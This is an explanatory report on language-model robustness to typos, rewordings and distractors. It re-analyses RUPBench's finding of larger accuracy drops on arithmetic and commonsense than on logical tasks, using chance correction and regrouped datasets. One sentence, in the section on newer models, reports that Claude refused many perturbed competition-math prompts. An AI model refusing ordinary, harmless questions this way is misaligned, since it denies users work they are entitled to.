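# Why language models seem more vulnerable to changed input on multi-step and commonsense tasks than on logical tasks

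## What does it mean for a model to be vulnerable to changed input?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers test how well a model reasons by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and reporting its accuracy, the percentage it gets right. That accuracy is measured on one exact wording of each question. If someone misspells a word or adds an irrelevant sentence, a model that had the right answer will sometimes give a wrong one. Researchers make changes like these, called perturbations, on purpose to see whether the answer changes. The more a model's accuracy falls, the more vulnerable it is to perturbations.

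Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, surveyed more than 250 studies and concluded that the abilities of the models of that time were sensitive to the specific input. Newer models still have this problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, the most damaging change to individual words, such as a typo or a stray space, lowered accuracy by about 9 points for GPT-5 and 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. A narrower question is whether the loss depends on the kind of reasoning a question requires.

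### Tokens and chains of thought

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 entries. The model then computes with a list of numbers that represents each token. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. Chang and Bergen give the example of "preposterous", which might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous".

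A typo is a bigger change for a model than for a person, because a misspelled word often has no token of its own and breaks into fragments that are rare in ordinary text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the example of a question about ice melting on a metal surface, where swapping two letters turns "melted" into "meltde". A human reader barely notices, but the model may receive quite different tokens at that point. Putting "um" in front of the question, by contrast, adds familiar text and leaves the other tokens mostly unchanged.

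Models often write out their reasoning in steps before they answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this a chain of thought and showed that prompting for one improves results on arithmetic and commonsense tasks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a fairly small model on arithmetic problems and got 20.6% accuracy when it wrote out the steps, against 5.2% when it gave only the final answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong number near the start can carry through to the final answer.

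### Three kinds of question

The problems in that experiment come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected from human writers. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a very short one, which asks how many clips Natalia sells in total if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. She sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72. The task is multi-step because the second calculation depends on the result of the first. In research on perturbations, "multi-step" mostly refers to arithmetic word problems like this one.

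Commonsense questions look quite different. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) collected about 12,000 of them from crowd workers for *CommonsenseQA*. The questions average only about 13 tokens, and each has five possible answers. One asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, and offers waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. The question doesn't state that water comes down from above at a waterfall, so whoever answers has to know that already.

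A logical question supplies most of the facts needed to answer it. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 four-option questions from China's civil service examination. In one of them, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. The only option that follows is that somebody supervises a person who earns less. The other three depend on Mark's salary, which the passage doesn't give.

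Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, built a similar set from American law and business school admission tests. In one passage, drivers who always use headlights where they are optional in good visibility have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory does not reduce the number of collisions. The correct option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require it.

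Researchers label datasets "multi-step", "commonsense" or "logical", but these labels overlap a good deal. For example, a logic puzzle from LogiQA involves six footballers, U to Z. Exactly one of V and X plays. If U plays, so does V. If W plays, so does X. If Y and Z both play, so does W. Given that U and Z play, V plays, so X does not, so W does not, so Y does not. The puzzle takes four dependent steps, twice as many as the problem about Natalia's clips.

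The overlap runs in other directions too:

- The headlights answer works only for someone who knows that careful drivers crash less, which is everyday knowledge and appears nowhere in the passage.
- The solution to the Natalia problem assumes that each friend bought one clip, which the problem does not say. Cobbe and colleagues themselves compare GSM8K with CommonsenseQA, because some items need background knowledge such as the number of days in a week, and with LogiQA, because the main difficulty lies in interpreting the question and reasoning through it.
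- Commonsense questions can need more than one inference. When Talmor and colleagues analysed 100 of theirs, they counted an average of 1.75 commonsense skills per question.

Researchers also disagree on how to classify the datasets. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists GSM8K among its logical reasoning datasets. Wang and Zhao (2024), in *RUPBench*, put the ART dataset under logical reasoning, although the paper that introduced it is titled "Abductive commonsense reasoning". Any comparison between "logical" and "commonsense" tasks is therefore a comparison between particular datasets, and classifying them differently could change the result.

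### Changing the text and changing the problem

The Natalia problem, slightly shortened, can show the main types of perturbation:

| Change | Resulting question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many clips did she sell in all? | 72 |
| Typo | Natalia sold clips to 48 freinds in April and hlaf as many in May. How many clips did she sell in all? | 72 |
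| Rewording | In April, 48 friends bought clips from Natalia. Her sales in May were half that. What was her total for the two months? | 72 |
| Distractor | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Her brother owns 15 stamps. How many clips did she sell in all? | 72 |
| Changed fact | Natalia sold clips to 60 friends in April and half as many in May. How many clips did she sell in all? | 90 |

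The typo and the rewording are surface perturbations. They change how the text looks, but the researcher intends them to preserve its meaning and the correct answer. The last row shows a structural perturbation, which changes the material used in the reasoning, such as the facts, the rules, the order of the premises or the answer options. This may change the correct answer, as it does here, but it doesn't have to. For example, listing the rules of the football puzzle in a different order would not change the line-up.

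A distractor, an added sentence or clause irrelevant to the answer, does not fit neatly into either group. It keeps the original wording and the correct answer but adds a fact that the model has to leave out of the calculation.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, drew a related distinction, adapted from software testing. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a known way, or at least not move in the wrong direction. For a program that rates the mood of tweets to airlines, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should change nothing, while adding "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive. Invariance tests alone are not enough, because a useless program that gave the same answer to every input would pass them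 all.

Perturbations with the same name can also differ a lot in strength. Zhu and colleagues alter one letter in 10% of the words in their main results, while Romanou and colleagues by default give every word a 50% chance of a typo.

### Why the answer should stay the same

The standard for surface perturbations is invariance, which means the answer should not change. A person who understands the Natalia problem will answer 72 with or without the typos. If a model gets the clean version right and the misspelled one wrong, then either it was lucky on the clean version or its success depended on details of the wording that are irrelevant to the problem. A model can also be invariant and wrong, for example if it answers 96 to both versions.

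All this assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a typo turns 48 into 84, the correct total becomes 126, so a model that answers 126 is right. Researchers therefore have to check their perturbations, and some checks are more reassuring than others.

Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it keeps the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it, so they blocked typos in equations. They then had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered with the four types of change most likely to cause trouble. It found five that broke the rule, a preservation rate of about 99.8%. The failures included splitting "greater than", which damaged the logic of a question, and deleting a small word like "of", which made the relation between two quantities unclear.

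The 99.8% figure is probably somewhat too high. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched the judge's in 94% of cases. Since the judge hardly ever objected, most of the disagreements were presumably cases where an expert thought something essential was missing. Even so, the large majority of these perturbations look sound.

In other studies, it is less certain that the changed input kept its meaning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered the instruction that comes before a question but not the question itself. At least 85% of the people in their human study found the altered instructions acceptable, though the researchers acknowledge that some had drifted from the intended meaning. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) includes a setting with very heavy typos and cautions that readers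 may no longer be able to recover information the task depends on. When that information is lost, a wrong answer is weak evidence against the model. If heavy typos destroy necessary information more often in one task's dataset than in another's, models will also look more vulnerable on the first task for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of vulnerability is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points. If a model scores 80% on the original questions and 70% on the changed ones, the drop is 10 points.

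Zhu, Wang and colleagues thought absolute drops could mislead, because models start from very different accuracies on different datasets. They introduced the performance drop rate (PDR), which divides the drop by the accuracy before the perturbation:

PDR = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

In the example, the PDR is (80 − 70) ÷ 80 = 12.5%. A model that fell from 40% to 30% would also lose 10 points, but its PDR would be 25%. A negative PDR means that accuracy went up after the perturbation, which does happen. Other papers have adopted the measure. For instance, *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to plain accuracy.

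PDR doesn't account for the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would reach. The chance level is 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 25% on LogiQA and ReClor, which have four. It is close to zero on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. A model that a perturbation reduced to pure guessing would therefore still answer about a quarter of LogiQA questions correctly, but almost none of the GSM8K questions. A chance-corrected drop allows for this by counting only accuracy above the chance level.

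A drop in average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. A flip is an item that the model answered correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it. Suppose two models each fall from 80% to 70% accuracy on the same 100 questions. The first might have 10 flips and no other changes, while the second might have 25 flips and 15 answers that went from wrong to right. Their accuracy drop and PDR are identical, but the second model is much less stable.

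Wang and Zhao reported that, on average, language models lost a larger share of their accuracy to perturbed input on arithmetic and commonsense tasks than on logical ones. This share is called the performance drop rate (PDR).

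## Where does the claim of a gap come from?

The claim goes back to RUPBench, the Reasoning Under Perturbations Benchmark, which Wang and Zhao released in June 2024. They took 15 existing datasets, altered each question in nine ways, and compared how seven language models did on the original and altered versions. They thought earlier robustness studies had covered too few tasks or too few types of perturbation. RUPBench applies the same changes to arithmetic, commonsense and logical questions, so the effects on each can be compared directly.

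### The datasets

Wang and Zhao sorted the datasets into four categories:

- **Commonsense (nine datasets):** CommonsenseQA, TRAM (how long, how often or in what order things happen), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), QASC (school science), Social IQA (social situations), Cosmos QA (inferences from short narratives), NumerSense (filling in a missing number), RiddleSense (riddles) and ETHICS (moral judgements).
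- **Arithmetic (two datasets):** GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options.
- **Logical (three datasets):** ReClor, LogiQA2.0 (a later version of LogiQA) and ART, which asks for the most plausible explanation of two observations.
- **Knowledge-intensive (one dataset):** MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects.

These categories are very uneven. With only two arithmetic datasets and three logical ones, a single odd dataset can shift either average considerably.

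### The nine perturbations

| Perturbation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophones | Swaps words for others that sound alike | "Where do apples form" becomes "Where deux apple's form" |
| Typos | Swaps, inserts, deletes or replaces characters | "finish wood table" becomes "funish womod table" |
| Leetspeak | Replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols | "write" becomes "WR1735" |
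| It-cleft | Puts part of the sentence after "It was" | "The dog chased the cat" becomes "It was the dog that chased the cat" |
| Wh-cleft | Rebuilds the sentence around a word like "what" | The same sentence becomes "What the dog chased was the cat" |
| Compound variations | Inserts conjunctions and quantifiers, and changes punctuation | A riddle that starts with "What is" now starts with "If What is" |
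| Red herrings | Adds plausible but irrelevant information | A problem about newspaper deliveries now mentions that James wakes up at 5 am |
| Inserted links | Scatters web links and social media handles through the text | "@newswire" appears in the middle of a sentence |
| Redundant phrases | Adds trivially true statements | "and false is not true" |

The first six are surface perturbations and the last three are distractors, so the results don't cover structural perturbations.

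GPT-4o wrote the red herrings and was also one of the seven models tested. It is hard to know whether this made the red herrings easier or harder for GPT-4o than for the other models.

Wang and Zhao left all numbers in the two arithmetic datasets unchanged so that the answers would stay the same. Ten people with at least an undergraduate degree then reviewed the altered questions. They rewrote unreadable ones, and a question passed once six of the ten approved it. The full benchmark has 365,580 altered questions, so having all ten people review every question would have taken over 3.6 million readings. Wang and Zhao don't report how the reviewers divided the work, how often they disagreed or how many questions they rewrote.

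Some of the published examples suggest that the reviewers were fairly lenient. The typo example alters five of the eleven words in a question about finishing a wooden table. The stray "If" is probably harmless in a riddle, but in a logic puzzle it could turn a fact into a condition. Wang and Zhao acknowledge in their documentation that some perturbations may introduce subtle ambiguities, which could affect some types of reasoning task more than others.

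### The test

The seven models were Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium, Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. To save money, Wang and Zhao drew a random sample of 300 questions from most datasets and used the original and nine altered versions of each. NumerSense has only 200 questions, and for MMLU they drew 50 per subject. The full sample includes about a sixth of the altered questions.

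Wang and Zhao averaged their results over three runs but report no error bars. They also set the models to choose the most likely token every time, so the three runs probably gave nearly identical answers and are little help in estimating sampling error. With 300 questions, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The PDR should be less uncertain, since it compares versions of the same questions and averages over nine perturbations. Still, I would not read much into a difference of two or three points between individual datasets.

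The prompts also differed between tasks. All of them contained five solved examples, but only the arithmetic prompts asked for a chain of thought. On all other datasets the models answered directly. Comparing arithmetic with logical tasks therefore also means comparing two ways of answering. Wang and Zhao list their limited range of prompting methods among the study's limitations.

### Results by dataset

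GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy. The table gives its results, with the range of PDRs across all seven models in the last column.

| Dataset | Category | GPT-4o accuracy before (%) | GPT-4o PDR (%) | PDR, all models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 83.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 to 28.5 |
| TRAM | Commonsense | 87.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 to 21.1 |
| PIQA | Commonsense | 91.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
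| QASC | Commonsense | 92.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 to 39.0 |
| Social IQA | Commonsense | 80.7 | 8.8 | 3.5 to 8.8 |
| Cosmos QA | Commonsense | 88.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 to 6.5 |
| NumerSense | Commonsense | 83.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 to 93.9 |
| RiddleSense | Commonsense | 89.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 to 24.9 |
| ETHICS | Commonsense | 94.7 | 7.8 | 6.8 to 13.3 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 94.1 | 22.5 | 18.2 to 49.8 |
| AQuA-RAT | Arithmetic | 48.2 | 12.3 | −2.0 to 19.2 |
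| ReClor | Logical | 77.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 to 13.2 |
| LogiQA2.0 | Logical | 72.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| ART | Logical | 87.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 to 10.3 |
| MMLU | Knowledge-intensive | 87.6 | 9.7 | 6.3 to 18.9 |

GPT-4o's largest loss was on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 94.1% to about 73%. Its losses on the nine commonsense datasets varied widely. Six had a lower PDR than ReClor, while QASC, RiddleSense and NumerSense raised the average.

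The NumerSense results look strange. Phi-3-mini had a PDR of 93.9%, so its accuracy fell from 66.4% to about 4%. The possible answers are the numbers from zero to ten and "no", so random guessing would get about 8%. Because the PDR is an average over nine perturbations, the model must have lost at least 45% of its accuracy under even the mildest one. Llama3-8B, with similar accuracy on the original questions, had a PDR of only 15.8%. Phi-3-mini may have stopped giving answers in the expected form, which would have little to do with everyday knowledge, but Wang and Zhao don't investigate this.

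The results also differed between the two arithmetic datasets. Every model lost at least 18% of its accuracy on GSM8K, while both Gemma models improved slightly on AQuA-RAT. Wang and Zhao suggest that some perturbations might accidentally help. But Gemma-2B got only 19.6% of the original AQuA-RAT questions right, about what guessing among five options would give, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

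### Results by category and model size

Wang and Zhao show the category averages only as bars in a chart. Averaging the PDRs in their table of results gives the following values:

| Model | Commonsense (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Logical (%) | MMLU (%) | All 15 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.9 | 24.8 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 21.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 20.7 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
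| Gemma-7B | 19.1 | 19.3 | 5.1 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.0 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 19.2 | 18.3 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 11.4 | 19.8 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

RUPBench's best evidence for a gap is that all seven models had a lower average PDR on logical tasks than on either commonsense or arithmetic tasks. Across the models, PDR averaged about 19% for arithmetic, 16% for commonsense and 7% for logical tasks. However, the models were all tested on the same few datasets, so their results aren't seven independent confirmations. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of score and on how one groups the datasets.

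Wang and Zhao conclude that larger models tend to be more robust. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The smallest model did have the highest average PDR, but the trend is otherwise weak:

- Llama3-8B tied with GPT-4o at 10.0% and did slightly better than Llama3-70B, which is almost nine times as large.
- Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium both averaged 16.3%.
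- Only in the Gemma family did the larger model clearly do better, with 16.0% against 21.2%.

On GSM8K, GPT-4o even lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy than Phi-3-mini did (22.5% against 22.2%).

### Which perturbations did the most damage?

Wang and Zhao also averaged the damage from each perturbation across all datasets and models. Leetspeak did the most damage (16.3%), followed by It-clefts (15.5%), Wh-clefts (15.1%) and typos (13.6%). Homophones came next, then red herrings (10.2%). Inserted links, redundant phrases and compound variations did the least damage. Wang and Zhao don't explain how they normalized these figures, so the figures are more useful as a ranking than as estimates of lost accuracy.

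The clefts' high ranking is surprising, because a well-formed cleft sentence is ordinary English. Wang and Zhao suggest that models may struggle with sentence structures unlike those in their training data. Another possibility is that the software sometimes produced clumsy or misleading rewrites.

The paper does not break down its results by both perturbation and task category, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether either typos or red herrings hurt arithmetic more than logic. A category's average could be high because all nine perturbations did moderate damage or because two or three did severe damage.

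### What kinds of mistakes did the models make?

Wang and Zhao inspected wrong answers to the altered questions by hand and sorted them into four types per category:

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Commonsense | Misread context (32.7%), overly literal reading (28.2%), reliance on surface patterns (23.8%), ignored details (15.3%) |
| Arithmetic | Calculation mistakes (35.9%), misunderstood wording (28.4%), wrong or missing steps (25.8%), confused units (9.9%) |
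| Logical | Faulty deduction (30.7%), inconsistency (27.0%), wrong assumptions (23.9%), misused connectives such as "only if" (18.4%) |
| Knowledge-intensive | Missing knowledge (40.3%), confused concepts (26.9%), factual errors (21.3%), misapplied data (11.5%) |

Many of the mistakes on altered questions probably had nothing to do with the alterations. GPT-4o got 22.8% of the original ReClor questions wrong and about 29.7% of the altered ones. If it mostly failed the same questions both times, about three quarters of its errors on the altered versions were on questions it also got wrong unaltered. On GSM8K, by contrast, its error rate rose from 5.9% to about 27%, so most of its errors on the altered questions were new.

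To isolate the effect of the perturbations, Wang and Zhao would have had to look only at answers that flipped when the input changed. They don't report these separately or say how many answers they inspected. The high share of calculation mistakes in arithmetic is equally consistent with typos disrupting the sums and with weak models being bad at sums anyway.

### The proposed explanation

In a two-sentence explanation, Wang and Zhao attribute the larger losses on commonsense and arithmetic tasks to a reliance on specific contextual knowledge and precise calculations, which perturbations disrupt more easily. They suggest that logical and knowledge-intensive tasks are more resilient because of their structure and extensive training data.

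This may be right, but no experiment in the paper tests it. One could test the first half by comparing questions that need the same knowledge but different amounts of calculation. Testing the second half would require a measure of how structured a task is, or of how much similar material the models saw in training.

Some of the results also fit the explanation poorly. PIQA depends on everyday physical knowledge, yet its PDR never exceeded 1.2%. MMLU depends on specific knowledge too, but it is in the resilient group. The arithmetic benchmark AQuA-RAT has 97,467 public training examples, while the logical benchmark ReClor has 4,638. These counts are a poor guide to what the models were trained on, but they give no reason to think that training covered logical tasks better than arithmetic ones.

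### Do the results still apply?

All seven models are now more than two years old. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest on grade-school problems with irrelevant clauses, uses GPT-4o to represent the best of the earlier generation and also tests the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. Some evidence suggests that the strongest models have become less vulnerable to changed input. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text perturbations to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and found frontier models largely resilient, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

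Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become robust on a task once they master it. In their experiments, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently models answered different versions of a question. One result in RUPBench fits this view poorly, since GSM8K was GPT-4o's second-best dataset but had its highest PDR. However, the two studies are hard to compare directly because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used lighter perturbations and did not test grade-school arithmetic.

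Nobody seems to have rerun RUPBench on newer models, and later papers mostly cite it as background. For example, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites it when discussing rewording but builds separate tests from 100 grade-school problems. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes RUPBench as a study of logical reasoning, although only three of its 15 datasets are in that category.

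The closest thing to an update is *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, which tested how changes to individual words affect models including GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. Two of its four datasets, GSM8K and PIQA, are also in RUPBench. The other two cover reading comprehension and choosing how a passage continues. Because none of the four is a logical dataset, the study can't show whether the gap persists in newer models.

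## How much of the gap comes from scoring and from the choice of datasets?

RUPBench's scoring and grouping may both make logical tasks look more robust than they are. PDR does not adjust for the marks a model can earn by guessing, which are plentiful on the logical datasets and almost absent on GSM8K. The category averages also depend on a few datasets that could reasonably be classified differently. Allowing for both removes most of the difference between commonsense and logical tasks for the two most accurate models, though some of it reappears on another scale, and the larger loss on GSM8K mostly remains.

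### How guessing hides damage

The same damage to a model's understanding produces a smaller PDR on some tests than on others, because a model can still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. This is called a floor effect. GPT-4o scored 77.2% on the original ReClor questions, where the chance level is 25%. Even if it understood none of the changed questions, its score would normally fall by only 52.2 points, a PDR of 68%. Its PDR could reach only 43% on ART, which has two options per question, but 100% on GSM8K.

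The chance-corrected drop removes the marks that guessing would earn:

chance-corrected drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − chance level)

The formula follows from the assumption that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with probability *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. If a perturbation makes it lose a share *d* of the answers it knew, it guesses on those too, and its accuracy falls by *d* × *k* × (1 − *c*). Since *k* × (1 − *c*) is the original accuracy minus *c*, the formula gives *d*.

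For GPT-4o on ReClor, a PDR of 8.9% means a loss of 77.2 × 0.089 = 6.9 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the original score was 52.2 points above chance, and the loss is 13% of that margin. On GSM8K the chance level is practically zero, so the drop stays at 22.5%. The correction therefore reduces the ratio of GPT-4o's GSM8K drop to its ReClor drop from 2.5 to 1.7.

Similar corrections are common elsewhere in model evaluation. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes a company leaderboard that subtracts the chance level and rescales the result, so that 60% on a four-option test becomes 46.67. For free-answer mathematics, the leaderboard sets the chance level to zero. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies this kind of correction to agreement rates, on the grounds that raw rates depend on the test's format as well as the model's consistency. *A Closer Look at Classification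 Evaluation Metrics* (2024) treats chance correction as a desirable property of a metric because it gives random guessing a known baseline score.

Robustness studies don't always do the same. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), which tests models on text with typos and other noise, uses the same formula as PDR under the name "Robustness Degradation Index".

The true floor may also be higher than chance, because the options can give the answer away, for example when one looks unlike the others. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four language models only the options, and in 11 of 12 cases the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained to pick answers without the questions reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2.

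If a model could get 40% on ReClor from the options alone, GPT-4o's corrected drop there would be 18% instead of 13%. But models that can use clues in the options don't necessarily rely on them. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on questions from six commonsense datasets and found no sign that they relied on the options alone when they could also see the question. The chance level therefore seems a reasonable starting floor, though it is probably too low for multiple-choice tests.

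### RUPBench after the correction

The table below covers the two most accurate models. Its figures were calculated for this report from the accuracies and PDRs that Wang and Zhao published.

| Dataset | Chance level (%) | GPT-4o: points lost | GPT-4o: corrected drop (%) | Llama3-70B: points lost | Llama3-70B: corrected drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
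| TRAM | 33.3 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| QASC | 12.5 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Social IQA | 33.3 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 6.2 | 15.1 |
| Cosmos QA | 25 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| NumerSense | 8.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| RiddleSense | 20 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 25.7 |
| ETHICS | 50 | 7.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 | 30.1 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 21.2 | 22.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| AQuA-RAT | 20 | 5.9 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 37.1 |
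| ReClor | 25 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| LogiQA2.0 | 25 or 50 | 4.8 | 10.1 or 21.1 | 4.2 | 11.9 or 40.7 |
| ART | 50 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 25 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

LogiQA2.0 has two values because Wang and Zhao list it as a mixture of two-option and four-option questions without giving the proportions. The true value lies between the two values.

A similar problem came up on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The site assumed that every question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had ten options, until ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% had fewer. The clean solution is to adjust the score for each question separately, as *MuseBench* (2026) does in a test of how well models understand works of art. A right answer counts as 1, and a wrong one counts as −1/3 with four options or −1 with two, so guessing averages zero in both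 cases. Doing this for LogiQA2.0 would require the individual answers.

The table below shows the average for each category. In the last column, the lower figure is calculated as if all LogiQA2.0 questions had four options, and the higher figure as if they all had two.

| Model | Measure | Commonsense (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Logical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PDR | 9.6 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | Corrected drop | 13.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 to 14.3 |
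| Llama3-70B | PDR | 11.4 | 19.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama3-70B | Corrected drop | 17.1 | 28.7 | 12.1 to 21.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | PDR | 19.2 | 18.3 | 9.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | Corrected drop | 26.3 | 25.9 | 19.5 to 29.5 |
| Llama3-8B | PDR | 10.0 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama3-8B | Corrected drop | 15.9 | 27.3 | 9.4 to 24.0 |

The correction raises every average, the logical ones proportionally the most. The ratio of GPT-4o's arithmetic loss to its logical loss falls from 2.7 to between 1.5 and 2. If all LogiQA2.0 questions have four options, the arithmetic gap barely changes in percentage points, from 11.0 to 11.1. The commonsense gap was already small. For GPT-4o, it shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.6 if the LogiQA2.0 questions have four options, and reverses if they have two. With an even mixture of two- and four-option questions, it would be about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama3-70B.

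Three models are missing from the table because they scored close to chance on some of the original questions, which makes the correction unreliable. Phi-3-mini got 56% on ETHICS, where guessing gets 50%, so its loss of only 4.3 points counts as 72% of its margin above chance. Gemma-2B scored 50.1% on PIQA, only 0.1 points above chance, so almost any change would produce an absurdly large percentage. The two-option values for LogiQA2.0 have the same weakness, especially for Llama3-8B, which started less than six points above 50%.

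The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses can also fail. Phi-3-mini scored below chance on the changed NumerSense input, so its corrected drop is 107%, which should be impossible under that assumption. This is another reason to distrust that result.

### Regrouping the datasets

Removing NumerSense lowers Phi-3-mini's average PDR on commonsense tasks from 20.7% to 11.5%, and Phi-3-medium's from 19.2% to 11.0%. Averaged over all seven models, the commonsense PDR falls from about 16% to 12%, compared with 7% for logical tasks. This one dataset of 200 questions therefore accounts for close to half of the published gap between commonsense and logical tasks.

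ART is grouped with the logical datasets, but it was introduced as a test of commonsense reasoning. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B lost less on it than on any other logical dataset, so moving it to the commonsense group lowers that group's average drop and raises the logical group's. The next table shows the corrected drops under each grouping, with LogiQA2.0 treated as four-option.

| Grouping | GPT-4o: commonsense (%) | GPT-4o: logical (%) | Llama3-70B: commonsense (%) | Llama3-70B: logical (%) |
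|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 13.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| Without NumerSense | 12.0 | 10.6 | 16.6 | 12.1 |
| ART moved to commonsense | 12.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Both changes | 11.6 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 15.7 |

With both changes, the gap disappears for these two models. It would nearly disappear even without the chance correction, since GPT-4o's PDRs would be 7.7% for commonsense tasks and 7.8% for logical tasks. Two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Phi-3-medium, still have corrected gaps of about two and three points, respectively.

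One objection to removing NumerSense is that deleting the dataset that contributes most to a gap is an easy way to close it. Removal is well justified for the Phi-3 models, whose NumerSense results look broken, but less so for GPT-4o and Llama3-70B, whose results look ordinary. Moving ART is easier to defend because the reason for moving it has nothing to do with its score, and for Llama3-70B that change alone is enough to close the gap.

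*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examined 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and found that choosing a different subset of tasks could drastically change which models ranked highest. RUPBench compares categories instead of models, but its averages are also sensitive to which datasets are included.

### The arithmetic gap rests on GSM8K

RUPBench's results for AQuA-RAT, one of its two arithmetic datasets, look doubtful. GPT-4o scored 48.2% on the original questions, but *Prompt Segmentation and Annotation Optimisation* (2026), a study of ways to improve prompts, reports a baseline of about 83% for the same model on AQuA. On GSM8K, the other arithmetic dataset, the two results nearly match, at 94.1% and 94.2%.

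Different questions or prompts could account for some of the difference on AQuA-RAT, but 34 points is a lot. Perhaps the scoring program marked many correct answers wrong. If so, the corrected drop is unreliable too. For example, if GPT-4o's true starting accuracy were 83% and it lost the same 5.9 points, its corrected drop would be about 9%, not 21%.

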